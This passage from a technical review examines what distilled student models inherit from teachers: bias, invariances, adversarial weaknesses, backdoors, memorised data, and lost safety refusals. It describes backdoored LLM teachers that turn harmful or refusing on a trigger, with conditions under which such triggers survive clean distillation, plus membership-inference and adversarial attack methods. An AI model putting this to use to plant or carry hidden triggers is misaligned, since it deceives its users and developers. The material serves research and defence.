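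Distilled students also had a larger drop in accuracy than independent ones on examples where the shortcut failed, but mainly because they did better on ordinary examples. Both groups were about equally accurate after the drop. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless suggest that matching the logits of an imperfect teacher may teach the student additional shortcuts.

### Social and political bias in language models

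A language model can pick up its teacher's bias from answers unrelated to the subject of that bias. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used teachers with different preferences about demographic groups to label ordinary task data that contained no opinions about those groups. The students picked up their teachers' preferences with every teacher, dataset and student model tested. The effect was strongest for teachers trained on opinions about religion and weakest when the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The effect depended on the teacher's training, which suggests that the students inherited the bias, but a student can lean the same way as its teacher without being as biased.

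Evidence of amplification comes mostly from models that learn from their own text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write biographies of people in six professions, then fine-tuned it on a mix of these and real ones. Compared with a control trained only on real biographies, the model was better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. When they repeated the process, half the data in each round was synthetic, written from prompts that didn't mention gender. Over the rounds, the salaries the model recommended rose for men and fell for women.

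After training on data that was half synthetic, GPT-4o-mini instead recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier training for fairness had made it favour under-represented groups. If so, synthetic data may strengthen whichever tendency a model already has. Each model was its own teacher, so these experiments can't show what a student would learn from a different model. Attempts to reduce the bias, such as masking words that identify a group or warning the model that a text may be biased, worked for some tasks and types of bias but not others.

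*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) also found that bias grew when models trained repeatedly on synthetic text. It measured bias as the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identified their profession. This gap generally widened before scores fell significantly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed it. When models trained repeatedly on human-written text, the gap stayed between about 11 and 13 points, which suggests that repetition alone did not cause the increase.

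Repeated training doesn't strengthen every bias, however. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), models learned from political tweets written by earlier models, and the share of politically neutral tweets rose over the generations. A shift can also affect every group in the same direction. *Cyborg Data* (2025) used a language model to grade student essays as training data for smaller graders. As the share of its grades in the data grew, scores for every demographic group fell further below those from human grading. A smaller grader trained on such data could learn to be too strict, but if it were equally strict towards everyone, it would not be biased against any one group.

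Some comparisons give little evidence of where a bias came from. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilled reasoning models stereotyped on 10.5% of harmless prompts and ordinary instruction-tuned models on 4.9%, but the two groups differ in other ways besides whether they had a teacher. A student's political leanings may also come from its own pretraining rather than its teacher, since *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that models' positions correlate with the political content of their training text. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) uses a more suitable control in its tests of social bias, training the same student model on human-written answers to the prompts that the teacher answered.

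Experiments with planted biases give clearer evidence, because researchers can compare a biased teacher with a clean one. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), students showed the planted bias more often than their teacher, particularly on tasks they had not been trained on. Students of a clean teacher did not show it. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) found that text from an ordinary teacher reduced bias in the student, while text from a manipulated teacher increased it. The increase was much larger when both models came from the same family.

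## Invariances, adversarial weaknesses and backdoors

Accuracy on ordinary test inputs doesn't show how a model responds when somebody alters them. A model is invariant to a change, such as a shift in colour, if its answer stays the same. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate alteration, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the model answer wrongly. A model that resists such alterations is adversarially robust. The usual distillation loss has no term for any of these properties, but students still acquire some of them from their teachers.

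### Colour, shape and where a network looks

Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet photos with randomly varied brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They distilled it into a ResNet-18 student using photos with ordinary colours. Then they recoloured the 50,000 validation photos and counted how often each model's answer stayed the same. The teacher's answer stayed the same for 92.5% of photos, compared with 71.3% for a student trained without the teacher and 82.1% for the distilled student. Distillation closed about half of the gap, although the student's training included no recoloured photos or teacher outputs for them.

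Two controls suggest that the student got its colour invariance from its teacher. When the teacher had no colour training, its student's agreement was considerably lower, so distillation alone doesn't explain the rise. The other control replaced the teacher with artificial soft labels, made by adding random noise to each hard label and applying a softmax. These labels raised the student's accuracy from 70.0% to 70.5%, compared with 71.1% with the real teacher, but barely affected its colour invariance.

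Other invariances behaved similarly. Students that trained only on the centre of each photo became more consistent across different crops if their teacher had trained on random crops. Students also became less sensitive to small shifts when their teacher had filters designed to reduce that sensitivity, even though the students had no such filters. Another test used images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. A teacher trained on stylised images followed the shape in about 81% of its correct answers, compared with about 21% for an independent student. Distillation on ordinary photos made the student rely more on shape, and the effect was larger when the soft labels had more weight in the loss.

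Distilled students also came to rely on more of the same parts of an image as their teachers. For 5,000 test photos, Ojha and colleagues computed heat maps of the regions that contributed most to the correct class, then checked whether the distilled student's map or an independent student's was more similar to the teacher's. If both students were independent, each one's map would be more similar about half the time. The distilled student's map was more similar clearly more often than that in both pairs of networks they tested. A soft label contains no locations, so the student must have picked this up indirectly, perhaps from how the teacher's confidence drops when a particular part of an object is missing.

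### Images built to fool the teacher

To test for shared weaknesses, Ojha and colleagues altered 5,000 photos to fool each teacher, using the teacher's own gradients. Starting from a photo $x_0$ with correct answer $y$, the attack repeats the following step five times:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big)$$

Here $J$ is the teacher's loss. Each step moves every pixel by a small amount $\eta$ in whichever direction increases the loss, and the clipping keeps every pixel close to its original value. The attack fooled the teachers about 85% of the time. The researchers kept the successful images and tested them on students that had not been used to generate them.

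Images that fooled a ResNet-50 teacher also fooled an independent ResNet-18 in 44.2% of cases and distilled students in 48% to 52%, depending on whether the students had matched the teacher's probabilities or its internal features. Distillation therefore closed at most a seventh of the gap between the independent model's 44.2% and the teacher's 100%, a much smaller share than for colour.

To check whether distillation makes students easier to fool in general, the researchers attacked students of a VGG19 teacher with images built against an unrelated ResNet-18. These images fooled distilled and independent students about equally often, so the extra weakness was specific to the teacher. It also appeared in distilled students that were no more accurate than an independent one.

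The effect was larger on CIFAR-100. With soft labels, the fooling rate rose from 31.2% to 48.6% for a ShuffleNetV1 student, from 42.4% to 51.9% for a VGG8 and from 36.6% to 43.3% for a MobileNetV2. An attacker who can download a public teacher would therefore have some advantage against private students of that teacher.

Convolutional students picked up little of their transformer teachers' colour invariance, adversarial weaknesses or preference for shape. One transformer followed shape 61.5% of the time, but distillation from it barely changed its convolutional student's preference for texture.

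### When robustness passes on

Robustness is a harder test of inheritance because the attacker now builds the images against the student itself. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after such an attack. The standard way to raise it is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct answers for the altered images. This is slow, so distillation would save time if a robust teacher could pass on its robustness through ordinary images.

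Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, found that this sometimes works. They distilled several teachers into a small MobileNetV2, using only soft labels on unaltered images. The table shows accuracy in per cent. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises a network when its outputs differ between an image and its altered version.

| Teacher | Dataset | Teacher, ordinary | Student, ordinary | Teacher, robust | Student, robust |
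|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | 76.9 | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 84.4 | 92.5 | 45.8 | 5.5 |
| WideResNet, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 85.6 | 56.6 | 21.7 |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | 59.9 | 25.5 | 28.4 | 1.3 |

The ResNet-18's student kept 86% of its teacher's robust accuracy, while the student of the slightly more robust WideResNet kept 12%. The WideResNet's student was also eight points more accurate than its teacher on ordinary images, which suggests that it had learned a different way of classifying them. On CIFAR-100, giving true labels 5% of the weight raised the student's ordinary accuracy from 25.5% to 75.9% but cut its robust accuracy to 0.02%.

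In *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) found almost no transfer of robustness on ImageNet when true labels had half the weight in the student's training loss. Against a weak attack, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 teacher had a robust accuracy of 59.4%, compared with 1.5% for its ResNet-18 student and 2.0% for an independent ResNet-18.

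A student can match its teacher's output on a photo without matching how that output changes when the photo is slightly altered. Suppose both models produce the same logits for a photo, with the correct class 2 above its closest rival, and an alteration reduces this lead by 1 in the teacher and by 3 in the student. Only the student misclassifies the altered photo. Even a linear student matches its teacher only in the input directions that the training examples cover, and ordinary photos probably cover few of the directions that an attack exploits.

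Shao and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any difference between the two models' input gradients, which measure how the loss responds to each pixel:

$$\lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_x H(y, q(x)) - \nabla_x H(y, p(x)) \big\rVert_2$$

They proved that a student that perfectly matches its teacher's outputs and gradients is at least as robust as the teacher, provided both networks are linear within the range of the attack. In practice, the penalty raised the ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 1.5% to 37.5% but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 66.3% to 54.2%. The penalty also worked between architectures. When a pretrained vision transformer learned from the robust ResNet-50, its robust accuracy rose from 24.6% to 50.4%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

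Some of this gain must come from the penalty itself rather than from the teacher, perhaps because the penalty smooths the student's responses. Under a stronger attack, one transformer teacher classified only 0.4% of images correctly, but its ResNet-18 student classified 50.0% correctly, so the student can't have inherited that robustness.

Goldblum and colleagues' own remedy was to attack the student during distillation. At each step, they find the small alteration $\delta$ that most harms the student, and train the student to give the altered image the soft label that the teacher gives the original:

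$$L = \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}(x)\,\|\,q^{(T)}(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, H\big(y, q(x)\big)$$

This is in effect adversarial training with better labels. With the ResNet-18 teacher, it raised the MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy from 38.2% to 50.2%, higher than the teacher's 44.5%.

A more robust teacher doesn't reliably produce a more robust student, even with this kind of training. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) used a related method to distill publicly available robust teachers into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows four of the teachers. The numbers in their names give each network's depth and width, and the last column shows how many of the images built to attack the student also worked against the teacher.

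| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Attacks also effective on teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 98% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 68% |
| WRN-94-16 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 15% |

The smallest teacher had the worst student, so the usual explanation, the capacity gap, does not fit here. Lee and Chung blame the teacher's overconfidence. If the teacher easily classifies the student's adversarial images correctly, it labels them with near certainty, so its soft labels become almost hard and the student overfits to those images. The robust accuracy of the last two students fell by 5 to 7 points from its peak during training, compared with 0.2 points for the first two. In a more direct test, Lee and Chung mixed true labels into a good teacher's outputs. The more they added, the less stable the student's predictions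 were under attack. Giving more weight to adversarial images that were also effective against the teacher made students more robust on all three datasets tested.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation once seemed to defend against adversarial examples even without a robust teacher. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained a teacher at a high temperature, distilled it at the same temperature into a student with the same architecture, and then ran the student at temperature 1. Their attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients that the attack relied on shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$, which they took as a sign that the network had become smoother. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive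 Distillation*, reported that the method also stopped a second attack, the fast gradient sign method.

The gradients had instead shrunk because the network was trained at a high temperature and then run at temperature 1. Suppose a two-class network trained at temperature 100 learns to give the correct class a probability of 99%. This takes a logit gap of about 460, since the softmax divides the gap by 100. At temperature 1, the same gap leaves the wrong class with a probability of about $10^{-200}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in. Dividing every logit by 100 restores the gradient without changing which logit is largest, so the network misclassifies the same altered images either way.

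Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, compared an ordinary network for handwritten digits with one distilled at temperature 100. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. They divided the logits by the temperature before computing gradients and made two other small changes to the original attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% against the ordinary network, so the distilled one was no safer.

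*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that stronger attacks succeeded 100% of the time against distilled networks on both digits and CIFAR-10. The average alteration needed was larger than for ordinary networks (2.2 rather than 1.76 on digits, and 0.60 rather than 0.33 on CIFAR-10), but its size had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05) across temperatures from 1 to 100. Adversarial images built against an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one if they fooled the ordinary network strongly enough, so an attacker didn't need the distilled network's gradients. Dividing the logits did not make the fast gradient sign method work again, and the paper does not explain why.

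The first row of Goldblum and colleagues' table shows the same pattern. They distilled an ordinary teacher at temperature 30, and neither it nor its students classified any image correctly under attack. The teacher in defensive distillation was not robust, so its students had no robustness to inherit from it.

### When a backdoor survives clean data

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare string or a visual pattern. Ordinary tests don't detect it because their inputs lack the trigger. An attacker could plant a backdoor in a teacher and publish the teacher for others to distil. If the transfer set is clean, meaning that it never contains the trigger, the teacher never shows the behaviour during distillation, which is a reason to expect that the student won't learn it.

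Distillation on clean data often fails to pass a backdoor on to the student. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero et al., 2025) tested six Llama 2 teachers with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. Each was distilled into a clean Llama 2 by training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on a standard set of instructions. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10% and 93% of requests, and the students to less than 6%. The trigger raised the students' rate by at most three percentage points. Attackers usually choose rare triggers so that nobody sets them off by accident, so the clean data contain almost nothing related to them.

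A backdoor can survive distillation if the clean data partly activate it. De Muri and colleagues also studied triggers whose parts were common in the data but rarely appeared together. The teacher's answers still looked normal, but each part moved the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the hidden behaviour, and the student learned from those probabilities. Given the full trigger, students showed the behaviour up to about 60% of the time, compared with roughly 10% for most students of a clean teacher. Some backdoors also survived when the developer used a different dataset from the one the attacker had expected.

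The same condition seems to hold for image classifiers. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) argues that distillation erases artificial triggers because they are absent from the student's images, and that a backdoor passes only if its trigger occurs there naturally. The attacks in *INK* (2023), which rely on natural image features, worked about as well on students as on teachers, sometimes better. Similar architectures also help a backdoor transfer. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024), students with architectures similar to their teachers' kept most of the backdoor under an existing method, and more than 10% of it under a method designed to remove it.

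Whether a language model inherits its teacher's backdoor can depend on whether it is trained on the teacher's probabilities or only on its text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, gave Qwen and Gemma teachers a backdoor that made them refuse requests containing a trigger. Students fine-tuned on the teachers' sampled text refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, no more than the models they started from. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on the same clean instructions refused up to 85.5% when parts of the trigger were common in the data. With other triggers, they still refused 6.5% to 46%.

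That last result conflicts with the findings of De Muri and colleagues, whose students also matched probabilities but hardly responded to rare triggers. The kind of behaviour being triggered may explain the difference. Chat models already refuse some requests, so a small push might be enough to make them refuse more, whereas complying with harmful requests goes against their training. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, so the difference may also be partly due to chance.

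The way researchers detect the behaviour can matter just as much. Mansurov and colleagues used another language model to judge whether an answer was a refusal. When they instead searched for the exact sentence planted in the teacher, they found it in none of the students' answers, because the students worded their refusals differently. Sumit and colleagues searched for the exact refusal and found that the planted string had essentially no specific effect on students trained on clean data, but they may have missed refusals with other wording.

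Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, showed that an attacker who tampers with the transfer set can give the student a backdoor that its teacher doesn't have. When both the teacher and the data are compromised, both can contribute to the student's backdoor. Sumit and colleagues' Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor with little help from the teacher when the trigger string came at the end of a request, but the teacher mattered more when the string appeared at random places. Selectivity, which measures how many more refusals the trigger causes than similar strings do, was 0.54 for distilled Gemma students and 0.10 for independent ones. For Llama, it was 0.19 and 0.03.

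The student's backdoor can also differ from the teacher's. Gemma teachers trained with the string at the end of requests also refused 44% to 89% of requests with the string in the middle. Their students, which had seen the string only at the end, refused 85% to 88% of requests with it there but only 10% to 14% with it in the middle. A developer who tested such a student only with the string in the middle could mistake the student for a nearly clean model.

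## Memorised training data

Language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, and that text may include private or copyrighted material. Some developers have proposed distillation as a privacy measure, reasoning that a student trained only on a teacher's outputs is never exposed to the teacher's training data.

Researchers test for memorisation in two main ways. The test for discoverable memorisation gives a model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly when it always picks the most likely next token. Membership inference is a less demanding test, in which an attacker who already has an example tries to tell whether it was in the training data, often from how confident the model is on it. Researchers usually report the attack's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random training example above a random unused one,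 with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

### When the student trains on the same text

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million passages from FineWeb, a collection of web text. They then distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same passages, using forward KL at temperature 2. For comparison, they trained a model of the student's size on those passages without the teacher, using ordinary cross-entropy. The distilled student memorised less than half as much as the independently trained model and predicted new text slightly better.

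The table gives the percentage of passages that each model memorised, for Pythia and two other model families. The last column is the percentage of the distilled student's memorised passages that its teacher had also memorised but the independent student had not.

| Family | Teacher | Independent student | Distilled student | Inherited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 3 |
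| OLMo-2 | 8.90 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 13 |
| Qwen-3 | 3.45 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 27 |

In the Pythia test, the teacher memorised 1,955 passages that the independent student did not, and the distilled student inherited only 18 of them. The distilled student memorised 706 passages in all, and the teacher and the independent student had both memorised 676 of these. Passages that all three models memorise tend to be repetitive and compress well. Inheritance was more common in Qwen-3, where the distilled student inherited roughly 700 passages, but these were still only 2% or 3% of those that its teacher had memorised and the independent student had not.

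A simple classifier could use a passage's compressibility and how well the teacher predicted it to predict whether the Pythia student would memorise it. The classifier caught every memorised passage in tests. At the error rate Borkar and colleagues report, it would also wrongly flag about 2,000 passages in a million, which a developer could easily do without. After they removed the 706 passages that the student had memorised, they repeated the distillation, and the new student memorised four passages.

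### Why soft labels reduce verbatim memorisation

This is partly because the distilled student's loss has no term for the actual next token. The student receives the passage as context, but its targets come from the teacher. If the teacher hasn't memorised a passage, little in the process trains the student to reproduce it.

That can't explain the 696 passages that the teacher and the independent student both memorised but the distilled student did not. The independent student gave the correct tokens high probability, but its predictions had more entropy than the teacher's. Borkar and colleagues call this forced memorisation, because cross-entropy keeps pushing a small model towards the exact next token even where the model remains uncertain. The distilled student was also uncertain, but gave the correct tokens lower probability. They argue that with soft targets, a student that can't match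 its teacher can learn a flatter distribution instead.

This account is incomplete, because the teacher was confident about these passages, so its soft labels at temperature 1 would have been close to hard ones. The raised temperature probably matters. Suppose the teacher gives the memorised token 95% and 50 other tokens 0.1% each. At temperature 2, the memorised token's share of the target falls to 38%, so the student is trained to put most of its probability on the alternatives. In line with this, students memorised less as the temperature rose.

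### When the teacher writes the text

Hard labels carry a greater risk of inheritance. Borkar and colleagues gave the Pythia teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage and fine-tuned a student on the teacher's most likely continuations. This student also memorised 0.07% of the original passages, but it inherited 50 that the independent student had not memorised, about 2.7 times as many as the soft-label student. When a teacher has memorised a passage, its most likely continuation is the rest of the passage, so the student trains directly on the private text. But the counts are small, and a teacher that samples its tokens would reproduce memorised passages less reliably.

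In machine translation, students trained on a teacher's translations memorised more than students trained without a teacher. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) reports experiments on five language pairs, in which teachers translated their own training sentences and smaller students trained on the results. These students reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations than students trained without a teacher. They also had a 57% higher rate of extractive memorisation, the share of reproduced translations that a model gives in full after seeing at most three quarters of the source. One model, shown only the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago team", added "national football". The students scored lower than their teachers on both measures.

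The two results differ partly because a translation is much easier to predict from its source sentence than 50 tokens of web text are from the previous 50. The translation teachers reproduced 18.4% of the original targets on average, so their students trained on much more of the original data than the Pythia student, whose teacher had memorised 0.33%.

The translation students also memorised text that their teachers had made up. The teacher's own wording accounted for 59% of the extractively memorised examples. The students repeated a phrase over and over 31% more often than independent students, although this varied widely between languages. They reproduced very little of what the teacher had translated with low confidence. Dankers and Raunak briefly fine-tuned the teacher on high-quality examples before it translated, which reduced the repetition by 59% and extractive memorisation by 24%,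 although the uncertainty on that last figure was just as large.

### Memorised labels the student never saw

All these students trained on the passages or sentences in question. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, asked whether soft labels on some memorised examples could reveal the labels of others. In their simplest test, a small network memorised points on a plane, each randomly assigned one of three labels. Students then trained on 60% of the points and were tested on the rest. A student trained on hard labels was right about 30% of the time, roughly chance, while one trained on soft labels was right about 50% of the time. Since the labels were random, the extra accuracy must have come from the teacher.

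Linear classifiers show when recovery can be complete. With $d$ features and no bias, $d$ soft labels are enough to determine a linear teacher's weights, as explained earlier, while the teacher can memorise up to about $2d$ random labels. If the teacher memorises $n$ examples and the student sees a fraction $\rho$ of them, the student recovers the rest when

$$\rho n \ge d \quad \text{and} \quad n \lesssim 2d$$

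Suppose there are 1,000 features and the teacher has memorised 1,500 labels. A student shown 80% of them has 1,200 soft labels, which is enough to find the weights and use them to recover the other 300 labels. A student shown half has only 750 soft labels, so it can predict the other 750 better than chance but cannot fully recover them.

Networks with a hidden layer behaved similarly but less smoothly. Some students first memorised the soft labels, which revealed a little about the missing examples. With enough data, they then learned the teacher's function, and their accuracy jumped to 100% on both seen and unseen examples.

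How much memorised data leaks to the student depends on the temperature. Behrens and Zdeborová trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, and stopped after it had memorised its 3,830 training sums but before it had learned the general rule. At temperature 10, students shown enough of those sums got all the rest right, but did as badly as the teacher on sums the teacher had never seen. At temperature 0.1, the soft labels were almost hard, and the students no longer depended on the teacher. With enough data, they learned the general rule. An extremely high temperature would also stop the leak, because it would make every label uniform.

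The effect also appears in a pretrained language model. A GPT-2 classifier memorised random labels for 6,000 sequences of random numbers, with 1,000 possible classes. Its students started from the same pretrained model and learned from its soft labels at temperature 20. No student recovered the teacher completely, but those trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest, respectively, compared with 0.1% by chance.

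In the hidden-layer networks, setting the smallest probabilities in each label to zero lowered accuracy on the held-out examples. Keeping only a teacher's highest logits, as NVIDIA does, might therefore block some of this leakage, but nobody seems to have tested that on a large model.

### Why soft labels both suppress and reveal memorised data

The two results are harder to reconcile at first when we consider what data the transfer sets contained. The Pythia student trained on every passage its teacher had memorised but inherited almost none of that memorisation, while the GPT-2 students recovered labels they had never been shown.

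Much of the difference comes from what the studies count. The verbatim test counts a passage only if the student gets 50 tokens in a row right. If a student got each token right 65% of the time, independently, it would recite fewer than one passage in a billion. At 99%, it would recite about 61% of passages. Behrens and Zdeborová ask for a single correct label and count any accuracy above chance. A student could therefore retain much of what its teacher memorised and still recite almost no passages verbatim.

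The structure of the data also matters. Because random labels follow no pattern, a student can predict the missing ones only by copying the teacher's peculiarities. With web text, a student can lower its loss a lot by learning the text's many patterns, without learning the rare details. The Pythia student was also about a ninth of its teacher's size, while most of the students that recovered random labels were the same size as their teachers.

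This may also be why temperature has opposite effects in the two sets of tests. In the Pythia test, the memorised token is the teacher's top answer, and a higher temperature reduces its weight. In the random-label tests, the information about missing examples lies in the small probabilities, which a higher temperature enlarges.

A phone number or password resembles a random label more than it resembles a web page, because it is short and nothing else in the text predicts it. Low rates of verbatim recitation are therefore weak evidence that a student has kept no such secrets. Exact matching can also miss near copies. Borkar and colleagues checked for these by string matching and found that distillation still reduced them, from 1,104 passages to 502. However, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) estimates that even approximate string matching would have missed at least nine tenths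 of the post-training data that its method extracted from models. Training a base model on the extracted data recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance, which suggests that distillation can amount to indirect training on the teacher's dataset.

### Membership inference

Membership inference can detect traces too faint for a student to recite. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, kept the teacher's private data out of the transfer set and removed near-duplicates from the image data. Their attack trains many models with and without a given example and notes the logit $z$ that each gives the correct answer. It then compares how likely the target model's logit would be in each case:

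$$\Lambda = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(z)}{p_{\text{out}}(z)}$$

A high ratio suggests that the example was in the training data. Distillation made this membership inference attack less accurate on average, but many examples gained almost no protection. For the least protected 5% of CIFAR-10 images, the attack's accuracy fell by less than eight percentage points.

Information about a training example passes through the teacher's predictions on other inputs. In one case, attackers inferred with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on a photo of a red parrot, using only its predictions on ten other images. Two of the ten showed birds. The others had similar red hues, and training on the parrot had slightly raised the probability the teacher gave them of being birds. Near-duplicates in the transfer set increased the risk, and lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 reduced it slightly.

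In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) found similar leakage in language models. They split a set of instructions at random, trained teachers on one half and distilled them on the other. All six distillation methods leaked, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.83 in one comparison. Reverse KL leaked less than forward KL, but training on more student-written text increased leakage. The usual form of on-policy distillation uses reverse KL on student-written text, so the two effects work against each other.

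Students trained on the teacher's text were the most exposed when the attacker could tolerate few false alarms. For image classifiers, low temperatures, which make labels harder, were found to be safer. The two findings are compatible because a hard label on another image is only a class name, while a language model's hard labels are text and can contain the private passage itself.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the tasks most exposed to membership inference, such as creative writing, differed from those whose text students recited most, such as answering questions about a given passage. Recitation in passage-based question answering may not always show memorisation, since the answer is often in the prompt.

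A student that learns about the teacher's data only from the teacher shouldn't leak more about that data than the teacher does. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) reports that, across 12 teacher-student pairs, attacks identified training examples more often in students than in teachers. But the attacks on students also wrongly flagged more examples that weren't in the training data, and overall accuracy was similar. An attack that simply flagged more examples would produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that distillation makes privacy worse.

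### Leaks from on-policy distillation

In some on-policy methods, the teacher receives a reference answer that the student does not. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) show in *Leaky Students* that an attacker can still use the student to infer which answers the teacher received. Older attacks mostly check the probability the student gives the reference answer, which on-policy training doesn't directly raise. The new attack samples responses from the student and looks for tokens that the student gives a higher probability than any of eight comparison models trained without the record being tested. Across 15 students, its average AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best older attack. Hiding the student's probabilities reduced the new attack's AUC to between 0.66 and 0.85.

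Other attacks have had mixed success. *Policy Alignment* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) identified which mathematics prompts a developer had used, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.94, but its attack needed the student's probabilities from before and after distillation, the teacher's probabilities and a set of known training prompts. *OP-Print* (Li and Wang, 2026) reached only 0.55 to 0.61 against self-distilled students, while standard attacks did little better than guessing. Lu and colleagues also found less leakage from self-distillation than from a separate teacher, though they tested this on one model. Their attack succeeded where older ones had nearly failed, so a weak result may be due more to the attack's limitations than to the student's privacy.

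Differentially private training, which limits each record's influence and adds noise, reduced the attack by Lu and colleagues to chance level on the student they tested. It also reduced the benefit of distillation, from 5.0 to 1.7 percentage points on competition mathematics and from 4.0 to almost nothing on medical questions.

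## Refusals and removed capabilities

Most of the properties covered so far pass at least partly from teacher to student, but others tend to be lost in distillation. A distilled student may refuse fewer harmful requests than its teacher does, and fewer than it did itself before distillation. It may also lack dangerous knowledge that its teacher still has but no longer shows, and that loss makes the student safer.

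### Refusals lost on harmless tasks

Developers often distil into a small language model that has already had safety training. If the transfer set contains only harmless tasks, the teacher's soft labels contain little information about when to refuse. Every example rewards a helpful answer, so an update that makes the student more compliant in general can lower the loss, and the loss does not penalise any resulting drop in refusals.

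Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured this in three model families. They distilled safety-trained teachers of 7 to 9 billion parameters into safety-trained students of 2 to 3 billion, using 15,000 ordinary instructions. Half of the loss was forward KL with the teacher, and half was the ordinary fine-tuning loss on reference answers. They also varied the chat template, the special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. "Tuned" students learned from the reference answers alone.

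| Student and test | Before | Tuned, chat template | Distilled, chat template | Tuned, no template | Distilled, no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 12.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 28.7 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
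| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 35.2 | 34.9 |

Distillation with the chat template made the Qwen, Gemma and Llama students less safe on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. But ordinary fine-tuning did about as much harm to Qwen on both tests and to Gemma on SORRY-Bench, so the teacher was not the cause in those cases. Only the Llama student's HarmBench results were much worse with a teacher than without one. Most of the damage seems to come from further training on harmless tasks, which is part of both distillation and ordinary fine-tuning.

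Budathoki and colleagues suggest that safety training links refusal to the chat markers, and that training on thousands of compliant answers after the same markers weakens the link. They conclude that the student's template matters most. Their figures are at least as consistent with the harm depending on teacher and student using the same template. The Gemma student's rate on SORRY-Bench was 51.4% when both models used the chat template. It was 18.3% when only the student used it and 16.9% when only the teacher did, both close to the original 16.0%. They don't report how useful these mixed students were alongside the safety results, so the students may have learned less from a mismatched teacher.

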